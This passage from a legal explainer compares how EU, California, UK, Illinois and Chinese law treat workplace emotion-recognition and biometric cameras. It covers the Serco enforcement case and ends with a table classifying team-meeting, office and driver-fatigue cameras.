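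Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, objected mainly to the bill's breadth. They pointed out that a security camera can't shut off automatically during a strike, so it might illegally "identify" workers taking part. They also wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, calls for help or inappropriate behaviour towards customers, and opposed the bill's coverage of contractors. Cities and counties feared that a court might read the bill as banning key fobs, GPS trackers and workplace chat programs.

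Many of these objections were reasonable, and the final text addresses most of them. Legislators removed the provision about protected activity, the limits on face recognition and the coverage of contractors. They also removed workers' right to sue. None of the objections required this, and the right to sue had little to do with whether security cameras and key fobs remained legal. Without it, enforcement falls largely to public officials, who may never hear about a system that employees don't know is there.

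### The United Kingdom, Illinois and China

The UK has no specific ban on reading employees' emotions, but its version of the GDPR applies. In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, ordered Serco Leisure and related organisations to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record attendance. The systems covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The regulator found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs would do, and had not offered staff a clear alternative.

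An employer would find it harder to defend using cameras to monitor emotions than Serco found it to defend using face scans to record attendance. Employers need to know who came to work, and face scans can establish that reliably. Software is much worse at identifying emotions, which employers also have less need to know. In 2022, the regulator in the Serco case warned that emotion-analysis technology might never work.

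Illinois regulates the collection of face data rather than the inference of emotions. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, the law behind the truck drivers' lawsuits, a company that scans someone's face geometry must explain in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the data, and must get a signed release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Unlike the European rules, the Illinois law lets an employer make signing the release a condition of employment.

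Expression software that can't identify anyone might fall outside the Illinois law. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify a person. That ruling doesn't bind the Illinois courts, and it wouldn't help an employer who links each score to a named employee through a face template.

China treats biometric data as sensitive. Companies may collect it only if they have a specific purpose and it is sufficiently necessary, and they must assess the effects on the people whose data they collect. But Chinese law also lets a company process employees' data without consent where this is necessary for managing staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. It is debatable whether managing staff ever requires a record of their moods. Further rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025, a year after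 the recordings in the Chinese office ended. They apply to software that identifies people, so they cover expression software only if it also identifies people.

### Three cameras

The table shows how the two emotion bans apply to three kinds of camera when an employer uses the cameras on ordinary staff, outside any research project.

| Camera | European Union | California from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
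| Team-meeting camera that predicts PERMA scores | Banned | Banned, at least for the "positive emotion" score |
| Office cameras that log expressions | Movements allowed under the emotion ban; emotion labels very probably banned | Probably the same |
| Driver-fatigue camera | Allowed | Very probably allowed |

The team-meeting camera is the clearest case of the three in the EU. A system like the one Müller and colleagues built estimates seven emotions for each face before it predicts anything else, so it infers emotions from biometric data even if the employer sees only a score for "accomplishment". Showing managers only a team average wouldn't change that, because the software must still analyse each person first. In a close parallel, the Commission's guidelines treat AI that monitors the emotional tone of teams on video calls as prohibited, even when it is used to prevent conflict.

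A developer might try to stay within the law by removing the emotion labels and predicting "relationships" from head movements and gaze alone. It is legally debatable whether good relationships are an emotion, and courts do not have to accept the Commission's broad reading. But the system would still have to satisfy the GDPR, and a company would struggle to show that it needs scores that were only slightly better than guessing in the student teams.

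Whether the emotion ban covers the office cameras depends on what the software logs. Recording that an employee frowned 40 times is legal under the ban, but labelling her "angry" very probably is not. Sun's "Hostile" state, for example, would be hard to describe as anything but an inference about emotions. Even a log of movements alone could become illegal if a manager used it to decide who was unhappy. The system that produces it might also count as high-risk AI, because the Act puts systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour in that category. A permanent record of everyone's facial movements would be very hard to justify as necessary under the GDPR.

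Fatigue cameras have the firmest legal support in Europe. EU rules require new cars, lorries and buses to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. These systems must delete their data immediately and must not share it with third parties. A fleet camera, however, often sends clips to a manager, so the fleet operator still needs a legal basis for the video and must tell drivers about it. If the camera is also used to detect anger or distress, the operator has to rely on the narrow safety exception.

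In California, closed eyes and yawning are probably not an "emotional state", and preventing crashes clearly counts as ensuring safety. If the vendor claimed to detect stress, its customers would face more legal risk, because courts have yet to decide whether stress is an emotional state and what the safety clause covers. In Illinois, an employer whose fatigue camera scans drivers' face geometry must get their signed releases before the first trip, whether or not the camera detects emotion.
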